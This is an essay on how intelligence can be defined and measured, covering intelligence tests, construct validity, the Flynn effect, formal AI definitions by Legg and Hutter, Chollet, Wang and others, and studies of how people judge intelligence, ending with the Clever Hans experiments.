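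Someone also has to decide which tests to use, and the definition cannot guide the decision. The journalist Walter Lippmann raised this problem in the *New Republic* a few months before Boring's article appeared there. In *The Mystery of the "A" Men* (1922), he denied that an intelligence test is a measure like a foot rule, because people have learned to isolate length in anything from soldiers to bricks but have not isolated intelligence in this way. A week later, in *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), he imagined a committee of two football coaches, a boxing promoter and a golf writer devising a one-hour test of athletic ability. If the coaches prevailed, the test might consist of sprinting and tackling, and some champion golfers would score poorly. The committee could hardly defend the test by defining athletic ability as whatever the test measures.

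The makers of intelligence tests had a prior idea of intelligence to work from. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) reports that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's test because its scores tended to agree with schoolteachers' opinions of their pupils. Without that agreement, they would have discarded it, as they had discarded measures of reaction time. This history favours the recognition view, at least as an account of how testing began, because teachers had picked out intelligent children without a definition and psychologists judged the test against those choices.

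### Construct validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl thought psychologists could eventually stop deferring to teachers. They compared the intelligence test to the thermometer. People first judged temperature by touch, and a column of mercury was interesting only because it rose when things felt hotter. But different observers agreed better about the mercury than about how things felt, and the readings led to more regular results. For example, samples of the same substance melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually a theory of moving molecules explained why mercury expands when heated. By then, nobody rejected a thermometer reading because it disagreed with touch. Cronbach and Meehl called this process lifting ourselves by our bootstraps and considered it legitimate.

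They thought something similar had happened to Binet's test. If a child has an IQ of 135 and three teachers complain that she is stupid, the psychologist doesn't conclude that the test has failed. A psychologist who finds no fault in how the examiner gave the test looks for something, such as the child's personality or study habits, that might have lowered her achievement or misled her teachers.

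Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the trait the test is named for. A "construct" is a trait that psychologists postulate to explain how people perform. Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it with other traits and with observable things, and they called this system of laws a nomological network. Learning more about a trait means adding laws to the network or making the existing ones more definite. On this view, a thermometer reading and an astronomer's estimate of the sun's temperature can concern the same quantity, even though the procedures have nothing in common, because the same theory covers both. This avoids needing a separate concept for each procedure, the problem that worried Hempel.

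Their worked example is an imaginary test, X, whose author claims it measures how prone people are to anxiety. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That alone proves little, since ambitious students might sweat too. But X also correlates at 0.45 with how tense a student's friends think he is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and patients with anxiety disorders score higher than other people. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes it fairly safe to rule out academic ambition as the trait X measures. No single result defines anxiety, and any of them could have come out differently.

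Cronbach and Meehl also imagined how a psychologist might revise her idea of intelligence as evidence came in. She starts with seven short tests that seem related to intellect. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities correlate with each other, so she keeps them and drops reaction time and two other simple tests. She decides that intelligence is skill with words. Then she finds that a coloured-block puzzle, which the examiner explains in mime, correlates strongly with the tests she kept, so she has to revise that idea. Revisions like these could fulfil Boring's promise to extend the definition.

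A psychologist who uses construct validity cannot say exactly what a trait is until she knows all the laws that involve it, a limit Cronbach and Meehl accepted. The people who use a test also need to accept roughly the same network of laws. If one psychologist thinks that aggressiveness means attacking people and another includes suppressed hostility, the same evidence may persuade only one of them that a test measures aggressiveness. Anastasi and Jensen, who disagreed about whether intelligence is one ability, would face the same difficulty.

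Psychologists have also done far too little validation. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few of them quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl advised, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, makes a harsher charge against intelligence testing. He agrees that bootstrapping is inevitable when a science begins, but argues that twentieth-century psychologists defined, measured and explained intelligence in a closed circle, using each activity to refine the others and making no real progress. Physicists escaped such a circle by linking temperature to pressure, melting and the motion of molecules. The case for intelligence tests must likewise rest on links to things other than more tests. The child with an IQ of 135 shows why this matters, because a psychologist who explains away every disagreement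 between scores and achievement is no longer testing her claim.

### Did intelligence rise?

The difference between these approaches matters most when test performance changes across generations. IQ scores don't show such changes, because publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition. Researchers can detect a rise only by comparing different generations' answers to the same questions, or by giving one group both the old test and the new one.

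On the U.S. Army's tests, soldiers' average score rose by about one standard deviation between 1917 and 1942, which is 15 points on the usual IQ scale. According to Humphreys's chapter in Linn's volume, a soldier with the median score in 1942 would have been above the 80th percentile in 1917. Men's schooling increased by about three years over the same period, and Humphreys names this as the important factor.

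In 1987 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, reported IQ gains of 5 to 25 points within a generation in 14 countries. His Dutch data were especially good because the armed forces had tested nearly all young men with the same 40 questions from Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the piece that completes an abstract pattern. Between the early 1950s and the early 1980s the conscripts gained about 20 points. Neither an easier test nor a change in who took it could explain this.

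Under Boring's definition, intelligence is the capacity to do well in the test. Dutch men did better, so they had become more intelligent. But Boring also identified intelligence with the factor common to many tests, which psychologists call *g*, and by that standard the answer is less clear. Arthur Jensen argued that the gains were hollow because they were not largest on the tests that reflect *g* most strongly. A strict follower of Bridgman would say only that Dutch men had improved at this 40-question procedure, and would treat any other test as a separate matter.

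To assess the tests' construct validity, we can check whether other things that depend on intelligence changed along with the scores. Flynn thought in 1987 that they had not. If scores follow a bell curve, a 20-point rise increases the share of people above 130 on the old scale from about 2% to about 25%. If the Dutch had become that much more intelligent, teachers should have found many more gifted children in their classrooms, and the country should have been enjoying a cultural renaissance. Flynn saw no sign of one and concluded that the tests measure something only weakly linked to intelligence.

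Humphreys was more impressed by the gains. He said that an average 18-year-old of 1942 learned military skills faster than his counterpart of 1917, though he gave no figures. When people replied that "real" intelligence surely had not increased, Humphreys compared their view to believing in a soul, which by definition nobody can observe. That is a fair reply to someone who would accept no evidence of a rise, but not to Flynn, who had named the evidence he expected to see.

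Cronbach and Meehl mention a rule for judging a test by the effects of coaching. If coaching improves both a pupil's test score and her schoolwork, the test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning and the rise in her score is genuine. If coaching raises only the score, the test is a poor measure. The soldiers' extra schooling looks more like the first case, as far as Humphreys's remark about their training can be trusted. Flynn thought the Dutch gains looked more like the second.

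A test might also work well for comparing people of the same age group but badly for comparing generations. Suppose few Dutch conscripts in 1952 had ever seen a pattern puzzle, but most conscripts in 1982 had. The best reasoners might still get the best scores in each year, so the test would be valid for comparing men who took it in the same year. But the difference in scores between the two years would partly reflect familiarity with puzzles.

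Flynn later took a more favourable view of the gains. In *Intelligence: Pre-Theory and Post-Theory* (2014), he wrote that they had made populations better at solving cognitively complex problems, and criticised Jensen for dismissing them because they didn't fit *g*. He cited findings that skills unrelated to *g* predict university performance, and that a growing variety of cognitive skills predicts economic growth. The university finding is better evidence, since economies grow for many reasons. The evidence suggests that people did get better at some useful kinds of thinking, but it doesn't show that they improved in all kinds by anything like 20 points.

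Scores have since fallen in some places. Humphreys described a real decline in American college entrance scores, which had levelled off by the time he wrote. He blamed lower expectations in schools and society generally. Among Norwegian conscripts, scores rose for men born up to about the mid-1970s and fell for those born later. The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed in 2018 that both trends also appear between brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so less intelligent parents having more children can't explain the decline.

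Under Boring's definition, the fall in Norwegian test scores means that Norwegians became less intelligent. A psychologist who relies on construct validity has to check the fall against schoolwork and other performance, as she should have checked the rise. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the Dutch gains as an effect of the test and then treat the Norwegian losses as proof that people are getting less intelligent.

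### Definitions that allow for a bad test

Humphreys defined intelligence as the repertoire of intellectual skills that a person has acquired and can use at a given time. This definition keeps intelligence observable without equating it with a score, since a test only samples the repertoire and can sample it badly. He wrote in Linn's volume that a repertoire in Spanish has to be sampled in Spanish, and he criticised a commercial intelligence test for using too few tasks, all of them marginal. On his account, reasoning and understanding language are central to the repertoire because they correlate highly with other intellectual tasks, while repeating strings of digits is marginal. Different tests can also sample the same repertoire, so a new test doesn't create a new concept of intelligence.

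The difficulty is in defining the word "intellectual". Humphreys (1994), in *Intelligence From the Standpoint of a (Pragmatic) Behaviorist*, defined it by the consensus of researchers in the area and thought that this avoided circularity. Flynn (1994) still called the definition circular. Jensen (1994) objected that expert opinion cannot settle which behaviour is intellectual, and argued that there must be some objective, empirical way to resolve disagreements.

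Humphreys could point out that the consensus had lasted some 80 years, with items much like those in Binet's first scale still in use. That is better than one committee's opinion, but his definition still starts from researchers recognising some tasks as intellectual. Their choices also affect the answer about the soldiers. A farm boy drafted in 1917 may have known how to judge a horse, mend a harness and read the weather, but little of this would appear in his score. If researchers counted those skills as intellectual, the gain by 1942 might look smaller.

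The philosopher Uljana Feest defends operational definitions by arguing that psychologists who offered them were only "partially and temporarily specifying their usage of certain concepts" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In her view, they were stating which observations they would take as signs of a thing, without claiming that the thing was nothing more than those observations. For example, Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed a way to make sure that one group of rats was hungrier than another. If he later found that active rats get hungry sooner, he could improve the definition.

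Feest's reading treats an operational definition as a kind of working definition, which weakens most of the objections. The test can be wrong, two tests can measure the same thing, and researchers can admit they had reasons for choosing a test. The reading also fits Boring, who offered his definition as a starting point. Even Bridgman conceded in 1938 that he had gone too far in equating meanings with operations, at least when people took the remark out of context. But a researcher who accepts Feest's reading can no longer end an argument about what intelligence is by pointing to a test, because she has only said what she will count as evidence for now.

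In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) pair an abstract definition of human intelligence with an operational one. The abstract definition is a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual and cognitive processes. The operational definition replaces the novel goal with "a novel standardized task with veridical scoring". "Standardized" means that everyone gets the same instructions and procedure, and "veridical" means that scoring relies on verifiably right answers. They define artificial intelligence in the same way, with computational algorithms in place of perceptual and cognitive processes.

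They specify maximal capacity because people who reason well on tests don't always do so in daily life, and the correlation between intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity is only about 0.45. They specify novelty because someone who has practised a task may be showing expertise, which they distinguish from intelligence.

Unlike the slogan "what the tests test", the abstract definition gives a psychologist grounds for rejecting a test. Question 12 fails the definition because its misprinted answer isn't verifiably right. The Dutch puzzles would become a worse test of intelligence as people became familiar with them, even if the manual never changed, so a higher score in 1982 need not mean higher intelligence.

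Gignac and Szodorai's operational definition, however, is looser than anything Bridgman had in mind. It describes conditions that many tests could meet, and two tests that meet them might still rank the same people differently. It is also hard to apply consistently. Their example of veridical scoring is a vocabulary question that asks for the meaning of "ambiguous". The question may be new to the person taking the test, but she can answer it only if she has already learned the word or can work it out from the choices. If that question counts as novel, so do many school exams, which Gignac and Szodorai would regard as tests of achievement. To exclude those exams, a psychologist has to say more about what makes a task new, and she will probably test her answer against cases where she already thinks she can tell intelligence from learning.

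## Can a formal definition of intelligence do better?

Some AI researchers try to avoid arguments over vague words such as "novel" by writing their definitions as equations. But an equation can precisely define something other than intelligence, so we still need a way to judge whether the definition is a good one.

### Carnap's four criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same problem with the word "probability". In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he described the task as explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves inquiry better. He saw little sense in calling an explication right or wrong, since the everyday concept is too vague to decide the matter. People can only ask whether it is satisfactory, and whether some other explication would be more so. The computer scientist Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*,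 applies Carnap's four criteria to intelligence:

- similarity, meaning that the new concept applies in most of the cases where people used the old one;
- exactness, meaning that the rules for using it are clear enough to connect it with other scientific concepts;
- fruitfulness, meaning that it helps researchers to state general laws;
- simplicity, which matters least and mainly decides between concepts that do equally well on the rest.

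Carnap did not require a new concept to be closely similar to the one it replaces. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, retells his example of fish. People once used the word for more or less anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept, which Carnap called Piscis, that excludes mammals. It is less similar to the old concept, but what zoologists learn about one species of Piscis, such as how its gills work, is much more likely to hold for the others. Some similarity is still needed, though. Chen imagines defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres, which would be exact and simple but is not what anyone means by intelligence.

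Exact numbers don't guarantee fruitfulness either. Carnap noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact test, then dropped the quantity when they found no laws connecting the scores with anything else.

Carnap also thought that people should be clear about which everyday concept they are trying to replace. He found that scholars who disagreed about probability often meant different things by the word. Some meant how strongly evidence supports a claim, and others meant how often something happens in the long run. He concluded that no single explication could serve both groups.

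### A score across every environment

Legg and Hutter's general definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turn this definition into an equation.

They start with an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment replies with an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each turn, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and receives a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

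The letter π stands for the agent, or more exactly for the rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of signals. The letter μ stands for the environment, which is a similar rule for observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V is always between 0 and 1. E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is then:

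Υ(π) = the sum, over every μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 2^(−10), or about 0.001, and each further bit halves the weight.

Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because E is infinite. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the series and gives 58 as the next number. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which have the most weight in the sum.

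The equation gives a low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue earns a very high reward at chess but is useless at anything else, and chess has little weight because describing it takes a fairly long program. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude agent that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. A definition can reclassify some cases, as the zoologists did with whales, though this ranking may seem odd to people who were impressed by Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter's reason for it is that Deep Blue would need its programmers to adapt it if the rules of chess changed, whereas Kasparov would still be a formidable player.

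Wang argues that a definition that did not even apply to a normal human being would be about something other than intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition does apply to humans, but nobody knows what score it gives them. Legg and Hutter say that it is hard to know how well a human would do in complex environments, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

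Nobody can find out exactly, either, because no program can compute K. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a short program that goes through all strings of digits in order, computes K for each, and prints the first whose K is more than a million bits. This short program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction, so the program for computing K cannot exist. Researchers can still get an upper limit on K for a particular string, because any program that prints the string is at least as long as the shortest one.

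Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. It is better to define randomness as the absence of any pattern and accept that every test will miss some patterns. This is a good reply, and a practical test could still run an agent on a random sample of short programs. Legg and Veness worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), though they acknowledged that building one is not straightforward.

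### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. K is therefore always relative to a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs.

Suppose there are only two environments. On one reference machine the first has K = 2 and the second has K = 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and agent B earns 0.2 and 0.9. A's score is 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or about 0.228. B's is 0.2/4 + 0.9/32, or about 0.078. On another machine, the first environment has the long program and the second has the short one:

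| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score when K is 2 and 5 | Score when K is 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.078 | 0.231 |

Although neither agent has changed, A is almost three times as intelligent as B on the first machine, and B is more than four times as intelligent as A on the second.

Mathematicians usually worry less about the choice of machine, because any reference machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to K. A translator of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a string whose shortest program has a billion bits. But the environments that matter most in Legg and Hutter's sum have the shortest programs, and a few extra bits change their weights a lot. An environment gets eight times as much weight if its shortest program has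 2 bits rather than 5.

Legg and Hutter admitted that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They examined AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives each its weight, drops those that don't fit what it has observed, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but by construction it gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine.

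A formal definition does not do better on every machine. Suppose AIXI's first action is "left", and an environment never rewards agents that start with "left" but gives all others the maximum reward forever. Leike and Hutter show that some machines give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that always chooses "right" scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter also prove, more generally, that for any rule a computer could follow, including doing nothing, some choice of weights gives an agent following that rule nearly the highest possible score. Most of the weight goes to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the rule and gives no reward from the first time it disobeys. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

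Their reference machines are contrived, and they call them unnatural themselves. Restricting the definition to natural machines would require knowing which machines those are, and nobody has worked that out. Markus Müller tried to find them by asking how easily different machines simulate each other, but the calculation had no stable solution. Another suggestion is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

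I don't think this makes the measure worthless, because any sensible reference machine will probably rank a person above a thermostat. The problem arises with pairs like A and B, which are good at different things, and these are the comparisons people most want a definition for.

Someone could also accept the sum but object to how it weights environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the effort to tie intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as the reason for giving simple environments more weight. A decision-maker who has to cope with a complicated world may not care much how she would have done in a simple one.

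### The price of a skill

Legg and Hutter's equation leaves out how an agent came by its skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet observes that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. The skill then reflects the developers' effort and is little evidence of how the system would cope with something new. So Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience.

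He measures all three in bits, using the same idea of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter, and expresses each as a share of the shortest program that does the task well enough. The system's priors are the share it already has before training, and its experience is the share it gets from training. Experience counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system, so repetition that a fast learner didn't need doesn't lower its score. The generalisation difficulty is the share still missing from the starting system combined with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. For each task, Chollet divides the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience.

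Here are three imaginary systems that end up equally skilled at the same task:

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hand-coded expert | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Heavily trained system | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The expert knew nearly everything at the start, and the heavily trained system met nearly everything in training. Neither had to work out much for itself, so both score about a twentieth as high as the quick learner. In the full equation, Chollet also multiplies each result by skill level and task value, allows for the chance that training fails, and averages over all tasks.

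The difficulty term is needed because the simplest program that worked in training may not generalise well. Chollet gives a small counterexample. In training, a system learns that the number −0.75 is "false" and that 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on −0.1, which is also true. A program that stored both training examples and copied the nearer one would have been right, although it takes more space to write down. Chollet concludes that being ready for surprises can require a longer program, and that the simplest behaviour that worked in the past may leave out something the system will need. Legg and Hutter can reply that they expected the simplest hypothesis to be right more often than its rivals, not every time.

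Chollet's definition fits one everyday use of the word well, since we often call children intelligent because they learn quickly. It may not fit other uses. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. The definition has been fruitful in at least one way, since Chollet used it to design ARC, a benchmark of grid puzzles. It is less exact than it seems, because no program can compute his quantities either, and they also depend on a reference machine, which matters most for tasks with short solutions. Its many terms also make it the least simple of the definitions here.

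### A translator that keeps learning

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition, an intelligent system adjusts to its environment even though it doesn't know enough and lacks the time or computing power to work everything out. Most people would not call a program that sorts a list intelligent, and Wang's definition also excludes it, since the program already has everything it needs for the job. Chen reports that Wang's was the most popular of nine definitions in a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers, 56% of whom agreed with it.

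Legg and Hutter had rejected an earlier version of Wang's definition. They argued that if resources are always limited, a definition doesn't need to mention the limits. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they said, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argued that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. The computer example is a difficulty for Wang. The rat is less of one, because Wang says that intelligence is a way of coping when resources run short, not that the system with fewer resources is the more intelligent.

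Wang and Chollet both care about learning, but their definitions differ in more than the mathematics. They give different results for a system that is highly skilled after vast training. Imagine a translation program that has read nearly everything ever published and translates better than most professionals. It keeps learning from users' corrections, though slowly. Each day it meets slang it has never seen, and it has only a few seconds for each sentence. Wang's definition counts it as intelligent, regardless of how much it has read. Under Chollet's, it is the heavily trained system in the table, which scores 0.05.

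Now suppose the developers freeze the program, so that it keeps translating but stops learning. Wang's definition no longer covers it, because it no longer adapts. Chollet would call the frozen program an output of intelligence and look for the intelligence in the system that produced it.

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, disagrees with both. He defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate more examples of it. A system passes his test if a chosen set of judges, which he calls distinguishers and which may be people or programs, can't tell the new examples from the originals by more than a small margin. If they can't tell the program's translations from good human ones, the program is intelligent at translation, whether or not it is frozen. Ng says that a system can be intelligent without being able to learn, and that one relying on memorised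 answers can qualify too. A photocopier would then seem to be highly intelligent about documents. Ng might accept this, since he counts a species that produces new generations of offspring as an expression of intelligence. But counting a photocopier as intelligent looks like a serious failure by Carnap's first criterion.

Ordinary usage does not settle the case of the translator. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and find that people disagree. The child learns faster, but the adult can do more. As with probability, one word may cover two concepts: how much someone can do, and how quickly they learn to do it. The first is what matters to someone who just wants a letter translated, while the second matters to someone who wants to know whether the program could learn a newly discovered language from a few pages.

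### Chen's verdict

Chen uses Carnap's four criteria to choose a single definition that would allow fair comparisons between people and AI systems. He examines six candidates and requires that a definition not badly neglect any of the criteria.

IQ scores work well for humans but poorly as a general definition, because programmers can build a machine that does well on the test but can do little else. Defining intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems is inexact, because what is complex for one person may be simple for another person or for a machine. Chen objects that maximising reward favours greed over patience, citing the experiment in which a child who waits gets more marshmallows than one who eats straight away. He treats Legg and Hutter's definition and Wang's as versions of adaptation, and finds them too broad. Tardigrades, for instance, adapt to freezing cold and high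 pressure, but hardly anyone thinks these microscopic animals are intelligent. If intelligence were learning efficiency, people would become less intelligent as they grew up, because children learn some things better than adults do. The last candidate, the ability to predict, is easy to test and applies to both people and machines. But it would make a weather-forecasting system intelligent, and it doesn't explain why someone who predicts rain should take an umbrella.

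Chen favours his own extension of the last candidate, which he calls the Extended Predictive Hypothesis. It defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction."

Some of Chen's objections don't apply to the definitions he criticizes. Legg and Hutter count the total reward over the whole future, so the patient child scores higher than the greedy one. They give an example much like the marshmallows, in which an agent can sit at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward now, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. A tardigrade would also do badly by their measure, because surviving the cold doesn't help it guess coin tosses. Chollet's definition divides by priors and experience so that developers can't raise a system's score just by supplying more of them, but Chen describes it as assuming unlimited data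 and prior knowledge.

Chen's own definition also has trouble meeting a standard he applies to the others. He faults reward as inexact because it means different things for a person and a machine, but so does "benefit". Taking an umbrella benefits a person because she would rather stay dry, but for a machine somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit. A researcher could also accept all of Chen's observations and still prefer a different definition. Wang expects this. He says the criteria often conflict and each researcher decides how much weight to give them, so the final choice is partly subjective.

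### Where judgement comes back in

All these definitions leave something for people to decide. Legg and Hutter decided which environments to include and how to weight them, and somebody still has to pick a reference machine. Wang's readers have to decide which changes count as adaptation. Ng has to choose a concept and a set of judges. He argues the choice of concept is not arbitrary, because some concepts serve people's needs better than others, but then someone has to decide whose needs matter.

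Chollet is the most open about this. He says that the value of each task and the skill level that counts as solving it are subjective. He limits the tasks to those that matter to humans, and thinks a test should assume only the knowledge people seem to be born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He thinks Legg and Hutter were mistaken in hoping to measure every possible intelligence on one scale, because a measure of intelligence always needs a range of application. He says he is not offering the "one true" definition and isn't looking for broad agreement.

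A supporter of the recognition view could say that she expected this, because researchers still rely on their sense of what is intelligent and the mathematics only hides it. *Universal Intelligence* offers good evidence for her view. When Legg and Hutter compare simple agents, they report more than once that the ranking comes out as they "would intuitively expect", and they count this in the equation's favour. They had to recognise the more intelligent agent before they could check the equation. Recognition can even be part of Ng's definition, since his judges may be people who give their opinion of the results.

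But several of these decisions have nothing to do with recognising intelligence. Watching someone play chess, for example, can't show that chess deserves a weight of 2^(−40). Chollet took his list of innate knowledge from developmental psychology and used it because he wanted a fair comparison between humans and machines. Decisions like these depend on what the researcher wants the definition for, and other people can check whether it serves that purpose. If systems that score well by Chollet's measure turned out to be no better than others at learning new tasks, he would have a reason to revise it, whatever anyone's intuitions were.

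The choice of reference machine changed which of A and B was more intelligent, whereas choosing between metres and feet never changes which of two rods is longer. Choosing a reference machine is more like choosing the points table that decathlon officials use to add up results in ten events. A different table could give the gold medal to a different athlete. People would say that the officials had to decide how much a good javelin throw is worth compared with a fast 100 metres. Few would conclude that we can only know all-round athletic ability when we see it.

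Researchers who use Legg and Hutter's equation also have to state their weights. If two of them disagree about whether A or B is more intelligent, they can work out that they agree about what each agent can do and disagree only about the weights. If each had just looked at the two agents and recognised a different one as more intelligent, neither could have said where they disagreed.

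## How reliably do people recognise intelligence?

Under the recognition view, people are the measuring instrument, and we can check them much as we would check a bathroom scale. Different observers should give the same answer, and that answer should match an independent standard. Agreement alone proves little, because a scale that is five kilos out can still show the same number every morning. We can check a scale against a known mass, but researchers have to choose a standard for intelligence, and they have made different choices for people, animals and machines.

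### One minute of film

Strangers are convenient to test because they know only what the researcher shows them. In *Convergence of Stranger Ratings of Personality and Intelligence with Self-Ratings, Partner Ratings* (1993), Borkenau and Liebler showed strangers videotapes of people who had also taken an intelligence test. The strangers' ratings of intelligence correlated with the people's self-ratings and with their acquaintances' ratings of them. They also correlated with the test scores, but only when the strangers had heard the sound. Nora Murphy, Judith Hall and Randall Colvin also reported in 2003 that ratings based on short recordings agreed with IQ scores.

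A judge can do better than chance and still often be wrong. Researchers usually report accuracy as a correlation between ratings and scores. If the correlation is 0.5 and both follow a bell curve, a judge comparing two people picked at random will give the higher rating to the one with the higher score two times out of three, compared with half the time by chance. At a correlation of 0.3 she would be right about 60% of the time, which might be enough for picking a quiz team but not for deciding which school a child should go to.

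How much judges agree depends partly on what they see. For *Thin slices of behavior as cues of personality and intelligence* (2004), Borkenau, Mauer and colleagues collected ratings of 600 people, each filmed in 15 episodes. Impressions of the same person's traits had an average consistency of 0.43 from one episode to another. The judges disagreed mainly because they had seen different behaviour, or because they interpreted the same behaviour differently. For example, a long pause might seem like careful thought to one judge and slowness to another. If 0.43 is typical of any two episodes, the standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.92 for the average of all 15. A teacher who sees a pupil all year should therefore form a much steadier impression than a stranger does in a minute, though that impression could still be wrong.

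To find out what misleads judges, psychologists compare how strongly a cue, such as a large vocabulary or a firm handshake, correlates with test scores and with judges' ratings. The first correlation shows how informative the cue is, and the second shows how much judges rely on it. A cue is misleading if judges rely on it although it has little to do with the scores.

*Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German study by Christoph Heine and colleagues in which 198 judges watched 50 one-minute videos and rated each person's intelligence on a five-point scale. The people in the videos read a weather report aloud, described something they had enjoyed, explained the word "symmetry" or took part in a short roleplay. Some judges were consistently more accurate than others. The better judges tended to score higher on intelligence tests and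 to be better at reading emotions, but women and empathetic people were no more accurate than other judges. Good judges relied on how clearly a person spoke, what they said and the vocabulary they used. Most of the judges were students, many of them in psychology, so the general public may do worse.

People also share beliefs about intelligence that would mislead them. *Beliefs about the relationships between personality and intelligence* reports that people strongly agreed with each other that a typical intelligent person is emotionally stable, extraverted, open to new experiences and conscientious. These traits typically correlate only weakly with test scores. The study asked about a typical person, so it doesn't show that judges use these beliefs when they assess a real one. If they do, a judge who overrates a cheerful, hard-working stranger will find that other judges agree with her because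 they are making the same mistake.

Every claim about accuracy here uses a test score as the standard. Many intelligence tests include a vocabulary section, so a judge who listens for vocabulary is partly giving the same test informally, and we should expect at least some agreement between her ratings and the scores. Any disagreement counts as her error. Suppose she gives a high rating to a man who uses few long words but tells a complicated story very well, and his test score is low. She may have misjudged him, or she may have noticed an ability that the test doesn't cover, but the correlation is the same in both cases.

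### The horse in the courtyard

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, was showing visitors a horse called Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. When asked for two fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He also appeared to read German, tell the time, know the calendar and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. Educators judged him to be at the level of a 13- or 14-year-old child.

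In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he tested the horse. He asked each question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. The two men then told each other their numbers and repeated the problem.

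| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

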